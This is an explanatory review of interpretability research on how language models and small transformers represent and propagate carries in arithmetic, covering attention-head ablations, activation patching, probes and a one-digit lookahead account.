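In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small six-layer transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. The recursion is the same as in addition, except that each column sum is a sum of products, so the incoming carry can reach 30 instead of being only 0 or 1.

With a space between digits, the best of three models got 89 percent of products exactly right, compared with 1 percent for a single model trained without spaces. One likely reason is that the model predicts each answer digit at the space before it. Without spaces, it has to make that prediction at the previous digit's position, while also representing that digit.

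At these spaces, Satariyan and colleagues found the carry laid out on a ring. When they reduced the activations before the thousands digit to two dimensions, the products formed a ring, and the position around it corresponded to the size of the incoming carry. They then tested whether the model uses this information:

1. Choose two products that have the same or nearly the same sum in the thousands column, but different incoming carries.
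2. Copy the activations at the space before the thousands digit from one product into the other.
3. Check whether the digit changes to the one that the copied carry would produce.

Swapping the signal between sums with carries of 5 and 10 after the fifth of the six layers changed the digit as expected in 84 percent of cases. When the difference between the carries varied, the digit shifted by the right amount at least 95 percent of the time. Since the column sums matched, the copied signal could represent either the carry or the total of carry and column sum. The same swap worked only partly for the next three columns to the left. In at least one of them, the model first assembles the carry at a neighbouring space and then moves it to the correct position.

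Products with no carries cover only a short arc of the ring, while those with many carries fill most of it. Satariyan and colleagues point out that the encoding is the same in both groups and the second merely contains more carry values, so the difference does not show a change of method. A carry of zero is one position on the ring. Most remaining errors were off by one, which could come from a small error in either the carry or the digit, since the model also represents digits on a circle.

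A small model might also add without representing carries. *Arithmetic with Language Models* proposes that its model, which adds binary numbers up to 127, converts each operand into an internal value, combines the values much as a curve-fitting program would, and converts the result back into digits. The model learned to add in fewer than 50 passes through the training data. When the researchers replaced the answers with random ones, which the model could only memorize, it had learned just 87.8 percent of them after 1,000 passes. This difference is good evidence that the model found a regularity in addition, but the regularity need not involve columns and carries. Establishing whether it does would require interventions like those on the carry signal.

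### Long carry chains in the training data

Training on random sums does little to make a model learn the full algorithm. In five-digit addition, a rule that checks only two columns to the right for carries gives the right answer to more than 98 percent of questions. In nine-digit addition, a carry that starts in the units column and passes through the other eight, as in 555555555+444444448, occurs about once in 220 million random sums. The addition and subtraction models were trained on only 1 to 4 million questions, so their training data would almost certainly have contained no such sum.

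The researchers therefore made hard cases common in the training data. They altered 60 percent of the questions. In many of these, they changed random digits of one operand so that those columns summed to 9. They also added subtractions with negative answers and subtractions with two identical numbers, because early models had failed on both.

Such data can't make up for a model that is too shallow. Quirke and Barez had also added extra long-chain sums to their one-layer model's training data, and the model still failed on them. In the later project, adding even more made one-layer models learn faster but not more accurate. A deep enough model, however, may not need special data if the numbers are short. In the three-digit sums that Kruthoff used, a carry can cross at most one undecided column. About 4 percent of all the sums contain such a carry, so a random training set would have included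 roughly 6,000 of them.

Kruthoff trained models on three-digit sums and tested them on six-digit ones. They got only 10 to 15 percent right, so they had not learned a procedure that works for numbers of any length. Adding 100 six-digit sums to the 150,150 three-digit ones raised one model's accuracy on six-digit sums to 93 percent. Inside this model, carrying was more spread out, and the final MLP block no longer had the clear function of adding the carried 1.

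Satariyan and colleagues also adjusted their data so that products with no, few and many carries were all well represented. They suggest that pretrained language models may lack such a systematic way of carrying because ordinary text never forced them to learn one.

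## Attention heads that supply the carry in Mistral, Llama 2 and Gemma

In small transformers trained only on sums, some parts can add digits while others supply the carry. Pretrained language models seem to divide the work similarly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, studied Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which all read and write numbers one digit at a time. When they stopped two attention heads in Gemma-7B from reading two of the digits, its accuracy on simple carry sums fell from 99 percent to 1 percent. The model still added the digits but left out the carry.

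### Carry chains and their look-alikes

The experiments use pairs of sums that differ in only one column. One sum has a carry chain of length d that reaches the first digit. The other, its look-alike, has the same undecided columns but no carry to pass through them. For example, 246+155=401 has a chain of length 2, and its look-alike is 246+152=398. A chain of length 1 has no undecided columns, so its look-alike is an ordinary sum without a carry, as when 44+28=72 is paired with 44+21=65.

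Wang and colleagues first measured how Mistral-7B predicts the first digit, using 100 sums of each kind for every chain length from 1 to 15. The model's predictions reliably distinguished the two kinds only at length 1. Beyond length 3 they were almost the same for both, although sums such as 13337+16663 = 30000 and 13337+16662 = 29999 have different first digits. ChatGPT 4 made a similar mistake when told to answer directly, often giving 900,000 for 633331+266667. The correct answer is 899,998, because the four columns after the first each sum to 9 and the last sums to 8, so no carry reaches the first digit.

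### Copying the signal from one digit

To write the first digit, the model has to bring information from the operands to the "=" sign. Each attention head does this by taking a weighted sum over the tokens so far:

head output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃ + …

The value vector vⱼ is the information that the head takes from token j, and the attention weight αⱼ sets how much of it the head uses. Wang and colleagues patched the value vectors, one head at a time:

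1. Run the carry sum and save the head's value vector at the digit that differs, such as the 8 in 44+28.
2. Run the look-alike, 44+21, with the saved vector in place of the one at the 1.
3. Measure how much the probability of the carry sum's first digit, 7, has risen.

The results are averages over 100 pairs. At length 1, a few heads had large effects. The two strongest in Mistral were head 30 in layer 20 and head 25 in layer 17, and the largest effect was a 52-percentage-point increase in the probability. In Llama 2, the two strongest were head 15 in layer 15 and head 23 in layer 13, and the largest effect was about 32 points. Adding extra digits before or after the sums hardly changed these results.

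Kruthoff had already found the same four heads by a different method. He looked for heads with a particular attention pattern in Zephyr 7B, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, and in Llemma 7B, a mathematical model descended from Llama 2. When he ablated them in pairs on four-digit sums, accuracy fell from 87 to 30 percent in Llemma and from 85 to about 35 percent in Zephyr. Kruthoff did not sort these sums by carry. Only about 17 percent of random four-digit sums have no carry out of the last three columns, so the ablated models must still have handled some carries correctly.

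He looked for a staircase pattern, which also appears in his small models. In this pattern, the carry heads attend to the column to the right of the one the model is about to write. For the hundreds digit of 252+163, Mistral's carry heads attend to the 5 and the 6 in the tens column, where a carry could start. For the tens digit, they attend to the 2 and the 3 in the units column.

Wang and colleagues describe the value vectors as encoding the carry, but another of their experiments suggests that the vectors encode digits. In that experiment, neither sum had a carry. For example, copying the signal for the 8 in 41+28=69 into 44+21=65 puts a 4 and an 8 together in the units column. The patching pointed to similar heads as before. The copied signal can't have been a finished carry, because the sum it came from had none. More likely, these heads bring over the two digits, and the model works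 out from them whether to carry.

MLP blocks in earlier layers also influenced the carry, but their effect nearly vanished when the researchers held the two strongest heads at their original activations. These blocks therefore probably prepare the information that the heads then move.

### Cutting the heads off from two digits

Patching showed that the signal is enough to produce a carry. To test whether it is also necessary, Wang and colleagues zeroed the attention weights on the two digits where the carry starts. They did this in the two strongest heads for each chain length and, for comparison, in randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

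| Model | Chain length | Look-alikes, intact model | Carry sums, intact model | Carry sums, top two heads cut off | Carry sums, random heads cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 98.32 | 99.21 | 34.80 | 96.99 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 80.24 | 29.99 | 24.51 | 29.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 23.26 | 17.93 | 17.09 | 17.45 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 98.09 | 91.17 | 17.51 | 88.92 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4 | 44.23 | 48.21 | 42.14 | 49.21 |
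| Llama-2-7B | 10 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-7B | 1 | 99.21 | 99.33 | 1.47 | 96.84 |
| Gemma-7B | 4 | 37.26 | 80.60 | 49.72 | 78.53 |
| Gemma-7B | 10 | 26.88 | 25.17 | 20.64 | 25.07 |

At length 1, removing the top two heads eliminates most of the ability to carry in all three models, while removing random heads reduces it by only two or three points. The remaining 34.80 percent in Mistral means some carry information also reaches the answer by other paths.

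Nearly all the wrong answers give the digit sum without the carry, so 44+28 would begin with 6 instead of 7. Wang and colleagues put the share at 97.8 percent for Mistral, 98.3 percent for Llama 2 and 99.4 percent for Gemma. These must be shares of the answers that the ablation made wrong, since Mistral still got about a third of the sums right.

This fits a shared route with an added carry part, since disabling a separate route should have disrupted the digit sum too. But the result doesn't prove that the heads trigger a step that adds 1. Without information about the next column, "no carry" is also the better guess, because 55 of the 100 possible digit pairs sum to 9 or less.

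### Chains longer than one column

For longer chains, patching identifies different heads. The top two for length 2 are head 20 in layer 15 and head 17 in layer 3 in Mistral, and heads 4 and 7 in layer 14 in Llama 2. But the largest effect falls from 52 points at length 1 to about 2 at length 2 in Mistral, and from about 32 to about 4 in Llama 2. Wang and colleagues conclude that each of these heads processes carries of a particular length. With effects this small, we may learn little from the ranking about what a head normally does. The attention patterns also become disordered, with weight spread unevenly over the digits instead of concentrated on the column where the carry starts.

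The intact models' scores at length 4 partly reflect a general tendency to carry or not to carry. Mistral got 80 percent of the look-alikes right but only 30 percent of the carry sums, while Gemma got 37 and 81 percent. If a model couldn't tell the two kinds apart but otherwise added perfectly, its two accuracies would sum to 100. Mistral's sum to 110 and Gemma's to 118, so both models distinguish them a little. Gemma's top heads still matter at this length, since cutting them off lowers its accuracy on the carry sums by 31 points.

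Baeumel and colleagues explain such failures by a rule that looks only one digit ahead. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose instead that the model makes a noisy estimate of how much the columns to the right add up to. They call this quantity the carry potential:

Φ = t₁/10 + t₂/100 + t₃/1000 + …

Here t₁ is the column sum one place to the right of the digit being written, t₂ is the sum two places to the right, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit, Φ is 1.15 for 252+163 and 0.75 for 252+123, which are easy to tell apart. For 246+155 and 246+152, Φ is 1.01 and 0.98, which are on opposite sides of the threshold of 1 but differ by only 0.03.

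Wen and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model erred most often when Φ was close to a whole number, and they estimated the noise at about 0.05. Noise of this size in Mistral could explain why patching works so much better at length 1 than at length 2, but the estimate comes from a different model and a harder task.

### Telling the model when to carry

Attending to the wrong column explains only part of the models' errors on long carries. Wang and colleagues added 0.6 to the heads' attention weight on the column where the carry starts. For carry chains of length 4, accuracy rose from 30 to 42 percent in Mistral, from 48 to 58 percent in Llama 2 and from 81 to 93 percent in Gemma. At length 10, no model gained more than about 6 points. Wang and colleagues think the value vectors also lose information about the carry as chains get longer.

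They then used the same adjustments to improve Mistral's addition without any training. Before each digit of the answer, a program checks the operands and sets the attention weights:

- If no carry arrives, it cuts the length-1 heads off from the next column.
- If a carry arrives through a chain of length m, it increases the weight on the column where that carry starts, in the two heads for length m.

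Mistral's accuracy rose from about 2 to 38 percent on random 20-digit sums (2.98 to 38.21 in the detailed results) and from 48 to 72 percent on ten-digit sums. Accuracy on short sums hardly improved, since few of them contain a long carry chain. Wang and colleagues counted a carry chain longer than 1 in 17 percent of three-digit sums and 86 percent of 20-digit sums.

The gain shows that the heads can influence the carry in ordinary sums as well as in carefully matched pairs. It doesn't show that Mistral can find long carries on its own, because the program works out every carry and, in effect, gives the model the result. Even with this help, accuracy on 60-digit sums was only 0.22 percent, partly because Mistral increasingly adds digits from different columns as numbers get longer, and a correct carry can't fix that.

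### A second way to find the carry

Fine-tuning, or further training of a pretrained model on a narrower task, helped more with long chains. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google's next generation, on a mixture of 30 percent carry-chain sums, 30 percent look-alikes and 40 percent random sums. When the training data included chains of up to length 10, the model reached 99.67 percent accuracy on carry sums of length 4 and 91.72 percent on those of length 10.

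The model kept its original carry heads for short chains and gained two new kinds of head for longer ones. A target head attends to the digit where the carry starts. In 233331+366671=600002, it attends to the 7 in the tens column, which three undecided columns separate from the first digit. A detection head acts earlier, while the model is processing the second operand, and brings information about each digit of the first operand to the matching digit of the second. Wang and colleagues suggest that this lets the model detect whether a column sums to more than 9 and guide the target head's attention to the right place. When they disabled the detection head, the target head's attention became disordered, which supports the idea that the detection head acts first and guides the target head.

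The table shows accuracy on carry sums, in percent.

| Chain length | Intact | Detection head disabled | Target head disabled | Both disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.68 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.47 | 99.02 |
| 4 | 99.67 | 55.42 | 51.58 | 44.11 | 99.12 |
| 10 | 91.72 | 54.32 | 54.21 | 48.12 | 90.47 |

This is the closest thing to a switch in these experiments, because the length of the chain determines which heads the model needs. But the new heads provide a second way to find a carry, not necessarily a second way to add. The accuracy of about 50 percent on long chains is what we would expect if the model still adds the digits but guesses whether to carry. Testing this would require the same ablation on look-alikes, which the model should also get wrong about half the time if it is guessing. Wang and colleagues also don't report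 what happens to long chains in the fine-tuned model when they ablate its original carry heads.

A similar pair of heads appeared in a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. Gemma2-2B was trained on chains up to length 10, and its accuracy dropped sharply on longer ones. At length 12, patching revealed no head with a substantial effect.

### Looking for a carry that can be swapped

A model that carries might store the carry as a separate signal, such as 1 for "carry" and 0 for "no carry". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for such a signal in two-digit addition as part of *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that analyse models' internals. They searched the residual stream at the last token and at the end of the second operand. If the signal exists, copying its value from 30+47, which has no carry, into 17+25 should change the answer from 42 to 32 and change nothing else.

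The attempts mostly failed. At the best layer, the best method produced the expected answer for 44 percent of pairs in Gemma-2 2B and 65 percent in Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues regard the Gemma result as no better than chance and the Llama result as a faint sign of success. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) used a new method and reached 46 percent in Gemma and 64 percent in Llama. Random directions scored 26 percent in both models. They also trained a controller to make Gemma-2 2B answer with or without the carry on request, which succeeded 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

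These results are compatible with the ablations. If the heads in Mistral and Gemma-7B deliver digits, the carry may never exist separately in a form that can be swapped. The strongest heads in Mistral are also three layers apart, so replacing the signal after a single layer might replace only part of it. Mueller and colleagues suggest instead that the models have no carry variable or that they represent it in a way that linear methods miss. None of these researchers tested the models in which Wang and colleagues ablated carry heads, so differences between models could also be part of the explanation.

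There is better evidence that column sums and carries are at least distinguishable. Wen and colleagues could read the last digit of the column sum from Qwen3-4B's final layer with 98.6 percent accuracy, and the incoming carry with 96.8 percent. They then replaced the model's answer digit with one calculated from these two readings. Correcting only the carry made 96.0 percent of digits right, compared with 90.5 percent when they corrected only the column sum, so the carry is the less reliable reading. A probe can't show that the model combines the two this way, but most of the model's errors were off by exactly one, as a wrong carry would produce.

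### The missing test on sums without carries

At length 1, Mistral and Gemma get about 99 percent of the sums right with or without a carry, so there is almost no difference in accuracy, the weakest of the four grades of evidence. Yet the ablation shows a clear difference in the parts they need for the two kinds of sum. Wang and colleagues did not build a full circuit for each kind and test it on the other, so there is no evidence of the second or third grade. Their ablation provides half of the fourth grade by showing that certain heads are necessary for carry sums.

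They report this ablation only for carry sums, but their later intervention indirectly tests sums without a carry. Whenever no carry arrives, the program cuts the same heads off from the next column. With this intervention, Llama 2's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 95.5 to 94.2 percent. More than half of random two-digit sums have no carry into the tens, so accuracy would have fallen much further if those sums needed the heads.

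The other half of the fourth grade would be a set of parts that only sums without a carry need. Researchers could look for these by patching between pairs such as 252+123 and 252+423, which differ in the hundreds digit and have no carries. They could then ablate the parts they find, both on these sums and on matched sums with a carry, such as 252+163. If the model has two routes, some ablations should damage only the sums without a carry. Researchers would also need to check the wrong answers, because digits that are too large by one could point to a part like the decision head in Kruthoff's small models instead of a separate route.

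*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes a related experiment on Llama 3 8B. The researchers changed the neurons that determine the units digit, so that the new digit should come with a carry, and checked whether the tens digit also went up by one. They concluded that separate mechanisms probably handle the carry. This again suggests that the model uses one set of parts for digits and another for carries, but the experiment doesn't test whether sums with and without a carry use the same parts for digits.

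The evidence so far fits a shared route for digit sums, with an added part for carries, better than two separate routes. This leaves open whether the shared route looks up the digit sums or computes them. In an earlier workshop paper from the same project, *Is Transformer a Stochastic Parrot?*, Wang, Yu and Ming (2024) concluded that most of the model's reasoning "still relies on statistical patterns". The later ablations can't confirm or refute this, because a model that had stored the answer to 44+28 would also need to read the units digits, 4 and 8, to retrieve it. Without them, it might well begin its answer with 6, the more common first digit for sums of the form 4_+2_.

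Wang and colleagues also did not sort their sums by operand frequency. Repeating the ablation on common and rare operands, matched for size and chain length, would show whether the same heads supply the carry for both.

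## One-digit lookahead and separate circuits for each digit

The carry heads in Mistral, Llama 2 and Gemma mostly attend to the column just to the right of the digit the model is writing. In February 2025, Baeumel and colleagues proposed that language models use no information from columns further right. They tested this on Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, and later on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

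Under their rule, the model replaces the true carry with a guess based on one column. For two operands, with tᵢ for the column sum as before,

guessed carry = ⌊tᵢ₋₁ / 10⌋ or ⌊(tᵢ₋₁ + 1) / 10⌋

answer digit = (tᵢ + guessed carry) mod 10

The first option assumes no carry arrives in the next column, and the second assumes one does. They give the same result unless the next column is undecided, in which case the model picks one at random. Quirke and Barez's one-layer transformer uses the same kind of incomplete algorithm, but its version covers two columns instead of one.

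### Five kinds of three-digit sum

Baeumel and colleagues sorted three-digit sums into five classes according to what happens to the right of the hundreds digit:

1. No carry, as in 231+124=355. The tens sum to 5, so the guessed carry is 0 and the first digit is right.
2. A carry from the units that stops in the tens, as in 236+125=361. The tens again sum to 5. The carry raises this only to 6, so ignoring the units does no harm.
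3. A carry from the units through an undecided column, as in 246+155=401. The tens sum to 9, and the rule picks 3 or 4 at random.
4. A direct carry from the tens, as in 252+163=415. The tens sum to 11, so the guessed carry is 1 and the first digit is right.
5. An undecided column with no carry, as in 256+142=398. The tens sum to 9, and the rule again picks 3 or 4 at random.

They tested each model on 100 sums per class, without solved examples. The table shows how often the first digit was correct, in percent.

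| Class | Rule | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No carry | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| 2. Units carry that stops | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| 3. Units carry through an undecided column | 50 | 77 | 81 | 68 | 94 | 100 |
| 4. Direct carry from the tens | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 5. Undecided column, no carry | 50 | 71 | 86 | 75 | 80 | 100 |

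Except for Llama-3-8B, which writes all three digits as one token, the models made most of their mistakes in the two classes where following the rule means guessing. Carries themselves were not the problem, because the models often failed on sums like 256+142, which have no carry, and handled direct carries about as well as other sums without one.

The rule does not predict what the models write after a wrong first digit. If a model starts its answer to 246+155 with 3, the rule predicts 301, because the units sum to 11 and carry 1 into the tens. The models tended to write 391 instead. When they started the answer to 256+142 with a wrong 4, they tended to write 400. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model is reducing the numerical error caused by its first digit. The model may instead be keeping its digits consistent with each other. A first digit of 3 implies that the tens column produced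 no carry, so the tens digit cannot be 0.

### Better than a coin flip

The rule predicts 50 percent accuracy in the two hard classes, but every model did much better. Baeumel and colleagues noticed that Gemma-2-9B reached 94 percent in class 3 and suggested that it tends to carry in uncertain cases. Such a tendency would lower its accuracy in class 5, where it still reached 80 percent.

A model that uses only the tens column can't distinguish class 3 from class 5, so its accuracies on the two classes should add up to about 100, as with carry chains and their look-alikes. They add up to 148 for Mistral-7B, 167 for Gemma-7B, 143 for Gemma-2-2B and 174 for Gemma-2-9B. With 100 sums per class, chance can't explain totals this far above 100, so these models must be using some information from the units.

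The noisy estimate of the carry potential that Wen and colleagues propose fits these numbers better. For an undecided tens column, the carry potential is 0.9 plus a hundredth of the units sum. If the noise is 0.05, as in Qwen3-4B, the expected accuracy with random units digits is about 68 percent in class 3 and 76 percent in class 5, which almost exactly matches Gemma-2-2B's results. The same calculation gives 97 percent or more in the other three classes. The match is partly luck, and the noise would have to be lower to fit Gemma-2-9B.

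The two accounts make different predictions within class 3. In 246+154 the units sum to 10, and in 249+159 they sum to 18. Under the one-digit rule, the model has a 50 percent chance of being right on both. With noise of 0.05, it has a 50 percent chance on the first and about a 95 percent chance on the second. Baeumel and colleagues don't break their results down by units sum, but a few hundred questions would be enough to test this.

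They also looked for the later digits inside the models by training linear probes on the activations at the last token before the answer, using 4,500 sums for training and 500 for testing. In the models that write one digit at a time, the probes read the hundreds digit well and the tens digit less well, but read the units digit with less than 24 percent accuracy at every layer, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

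Baeumel and colleagues conclude that these models do not use the units at this point. However, a carry depends only on whether the units sum to 10 or more, so a model could often determine it from a rough estimate of their size, without the exact units digit. The probes' low accuracy is therefore as consistent with a noisy estimate as with the one-digit rule.

### More operands, more undecided columns

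With more operands, a larger carry can come in, so more column sums are undecided. For k operands, the rule becomes

guessed carry = ⌊tᵢ₋₁ / 10⌋ or ⌊(tᵢ₋₁ + m) / 10⌋, where m = ⌊9k / 10⌋

Here m is the largest carry that a single column of k digits can produce. With four operands, m is 3, so a column is undecided if its sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. In 186+261+198+256=901, for example, the tens digits sum to 28, which would carry 2 to the hundreds. But the units sum to 21 and carry 2 to the tens, which raises the tens total to 30 and the carry to 3. In this case the rule picks a carry of 2 or 3 at random.

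Baeumel and colleagues calculate the rule's accuracy by treating all possible column sums as equally likely. For two operands, only one of the 19 possible sums, 9, is undecided, which gives 97.4 percent. But 9 is the most common sum of two random digits, occurring in 10 percent of cases, so the rule should score only 95 percent. For k operands, up to ten, the last digit of a column sum is equally likely to be any of the ten digits, and k−1 of them leave the column undecided. The rule's accuracy on random digits is therefore 1 − (k−1)/20.

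The table compares both versions of the prediction with how often two models got the hundreds digit right without solved examples, in percent.

| Operands | Undecided tens columns | Rule, equally likely sums | Rule, random digits | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 97.4 | 95 | 94.6 | 97.1 |
| 3 | 20 | 92.8 | 90 | 87.8 | 85.1 |
| 4 | 30 | 87.8 | 85 | 79.2 | 83.4 |
| 5 | 40 | 82.6 | 80 | 72.3 | 80.4 |
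| 6 | 50 | 77.3 | 75 | 64.3 | 66.1 |

The models' accuracy declines roughly as the rule predicts, and Baeumel and colleagues regard the rule as an upper limit on what the models can achieve. The limit isn't strict, since Gemma-7B got the hundreds digit right about 96 percent of the time with three operands when the prompt included one solved example, which is above both predictions.

Adding more operands also causes errors outside the undecided columns. The units digit never depends on a carry, yet Mistral's accuracy on it fell from 95.4 percent with two operands to 64.0 percent with four. Some of these errors may follow from wrong digits earlier in the same answer, as with 400 for 398. Others probably come from adding the column incorrectly. With eight or more operands, accuracy falls well below the rule's prediction, and Baeumel and colleagues suspect that models saw few such sums in training.

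### Carries between three-digit tokens

Llama-3-8B's near-perfect scores on three-digit sums show that it can resolve an undecided column when it writes all three digits at once. To test whether it can also do so across tokens, Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit sums, whose answers it writes as two three-digit tokens. The last digit of the first token is the thousands digit, which depends on whether adding the last three digits of the operands produces a carry.

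They compared sums with no carry, sums with a direct carry from the hundreds, and sums in which a carry starts in the tens and passes through hundreds digits that add up to 9, as in 111,382+111,634=223,016. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply in the last group. They later found a similar pattern in Llama-3-70B, which got the thousands digit right in 79 percent of sums with no carry, 67 percent of those with a direct carry, and 48 percent of those in the last group. Because it also made many mistakes on sums with no carry, columns that add up to 9 explain only some of its errors.

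Baeumel and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 uses the same one-digit lookahead as the other models. But Llama 3 scores perfectly on sums like 246+155, which require carrying across more than one column, so the one-digit limit seems to apply only to digits that the model will write in a later token.

### A pathway for direct carries

In the expanded version of their paper, Baeumel and colleagues looked for the parts of Gemma-2-9B that supply a direct carry. They used groups of MLP neurons that respond to the digits in a particular column. While the model is working out the hundreds digit, a large group responds to the hundreds digits of the operands. Another group, found mainly in layers 28 to 31, responds to the tens digits. They tested whether this second group passes on the carry:

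1. Run the model on 347+482=829, in which the tens sum to 12, and save the activations of the tens neurons.
2. Run it on 347+231=578, which has no carry, but overwrite the same neurons with the saved activations.
3. Check whether the first digit changes from 5 to 6.

Across 200 such pairs, the probability of the original digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the next higher digit rose by 48.8 points.

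The new digit appears in neither of the original answers, which begin with 5 and 8. The model must therefore have combined the hundreds digits of one sum with a carry from the other. This is good evidence for a shared route in which a separate part supplies the carry. It complements the evidence from attention heads, which bring over the digits of the next column. These neurons are a likely place for the model to work out whether those digits produce a carry.

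The experiment shows that the signal is sufficient in about half of cases. Showing that it is also necessary would require a swap in the other direction. The experiment also doesn't determine whether the neurons hold a finished carry or the size of the column sum.

Baeumel and colleagues found no group of neurons for the units digits and take this as further support for the one-digit rule. However, they chose the neurons using sums without carries. In such sums, the units have no effect on the hundreds digit, so the search would have missed neurons that respond only to a carry from the units. A search on sums like 246+155 and 246+152 would be a fairer test.

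### Separate neurons for units, tens and hundreds

The neuron groups come from *Modular Arithmetic*, which the same research group published in August 2025. That paper mainly studies models that write a three-digit answer as one token, so they have to produce the units, tens and hundreds in a single prediction. The researchers wanted to know whether the models work out each digit separately.

They ran each model on 1,000 additions without carries and gave every MLP neuron a score for each column. A neuron scores high for the units column if its activation is similar whenever the units digits are the same and different when they are not. For example, 157+431, 237+361 and 767+211 all have 7+1 in the units column, so a units neuron should have about the same activation in all three. Neurons that scored above a threshold for a column formed that column's circuit. In Llama 3 8B, about 60 percent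 of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of the three circuits, and the circuits overlapped little.

The researchers then swapped activations between sums. Copying the units circuit's activations from 261+512=773 into 347+231=578 should change only the last digit of the answer, giving 573. The table shows the percentage of swaps that changed the answer exactly as intended, for additions that differed in the second operand.

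| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |

These results use the threshold that worked best in each case, so they are somewhat optimistic. The circuits are also not perfectly separate. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units circuit raised the probability of the intended answer by 30.9 points, but an answer with both the units and tens digits replaced also gained 10.6 points. Most of the effect was still on the intended digit, which is hard to explain if the model retrieves 578 as a whole, because replacing part of the signal for one stored answer should not produce a new number with one digit from another sum. The model could still look up each digit in a small table of single-digit sums.

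Addition and subtraction used largely different neurons. Among the 100 highest-scoring neurons in each layer, the overlap was about 19 percent for the units digit, 9 percent for the tens and 20 percent for the hundreds. Studies of small transformers that learned both operations counted whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and found that most were used for both. The two findings are compatible because different neurons in one block can serve different operations.

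### 572 or 582

None of these sums had a carry. To see whether the units circuit also controls the carry into the tens, the researchers chose pairs in which only the sum they copied from had one:

1. Run Llama 3 8B on 347+415=762. The units are 7+5=12, so the units digit is 2 and there is a carry.
2. Copy the activations of the units circuit into 347+231=578, in which the units are 7+1=8.
3. Check whether the answer becomes 572 or 582.

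If the circuit supplied both the digit and the carry, the model should write 582, the correct answer to 347+235. If it supplied only the digit, the model should write 572, with the tens digit unchanged. Across 200 pairs, the probability of answers like 572 rose most, and the probability of answers like 582 rose much less.

The same happened in the tens column. When the researchers copied the tens circuit's activations from 347+482=829 into 347+231, the model favoured 528, which has only the new tens digit, over 628, which also has the carry.

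According to the heading of this part of the paper, additions with carries "employ the same mechanisms", but according to the text, separate mechanisms probably process the carry. These claims can both be true if they refer to different steps. The same units circuit sets the units digit whether or not the units sum produces a carry, while a separate mechanism supplies the carry to the tens.

The researchers chose the neurons using sums without carries, which may have contributed to this result. They could easily have missed neurons that become active only when a column reaches 10. The experiment shows that the units digit can change without the carry, but not where the carry comes from. The sums that received the new activations also had no carry. A stronger test of whether the digit circuits work the same way when there is a carry would copy activations into sums that already have one.

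The result for the tens looks like the opposite of the one in Gemma-2-9B, where copying the tens neurons on the same example sums did raise the hundreds digit. The tens neurons probably have different functions in the two models because the models are doing different tasks at that point. Llama 3 8B writes all three digits in one token, so it needs neurons that determine the tens digit of the answer. Gemma writes only the hundreds digit, so the tens matter only because they might produce a carry.

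### Reading a carry from the activations

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained linear probes to detect carries in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the model's activations at the last token before the answer to each three-digit sum. Each column had its own set of 1,000 sums, half of them with a carry in that column. Probe accuracy began to rise around layer 14 of 32 and was almost 100 percent for all three columns by layer 19.

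The correct answer became the model's top prediction only later, between layers 23 and 31. Yan sees this order, carries first and then the answer, as a sign that the model computes sums instead of recalling them, but acknowledges that establishing this would take experiments that change the activations.

Probe results for carries need particular caution because a linear probe could compute the carry itself, even if the model never did. The units produce a carry if their two digits add up to 10 or more. If the activations represent the size of each digit, the probe can add the two values and compare the total with a threshold. The timing fits this explanation, because *Modular Arithmetic* found that information about the operands reaches the last token of a closely related model, Llama 3 8B, in layers 15 and 16.

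The probes' high accuracy is also weak evidence that they work on undecided columns. A probe that used only the two tens digits, and always answered "no carry" when they summed to 9, would be right about 95 percent of the time on random sums. Showing that the model has resolved a chain would require testing the probe on undecided columns alone.

### A carry that was really the answer

The *MIB* benchmark requires a carry signal that can be swapped between sums, not just read. The best score for Llama-3.1 8B, 65 percent, is an average over two kinds of pairs. Mueller and colleagues show in an appendix that one kind is misleading.

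In the first kind, the tens digits are the same but only one of the sums has a carry. An example is copying a signal from 11+71=82 into 17+75=92. Removing the carry from 17+75 should lower the answer's tens digit by 1, giving 82. But 82 is also the answer to 11+71, so a method that copied the answer's tens digit, or the whole answer, would pass the test without finding a carry.

On these pairs, the researchers seemed to find a carry at the last token in the middle layers of Llama. They then tried random pairs, for example copying from 30+47=77 into 17+25=42. Removing the carry from the second sum should give 32, while copying the tens digit of the first sum's answer would give 72. They report "a total failure" on random pairs and conclude that the apparent carry was probably the tens digit of the answer.

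Roughly half of the random pairs have the same carry, so a method that changed nothing would succeed on those and on none of the matched pairs. It would score about 25 percent overall, close to the 26 percent that Muratore and Mathis measured for random directions. A method that copied the tens digit of the answer would succeed on all the matched pairs and about one in ten random pairs, scoring about 55 percent overall. Llama's 65 percent is only slightly better than this score, which comes from copying the wrong signal.

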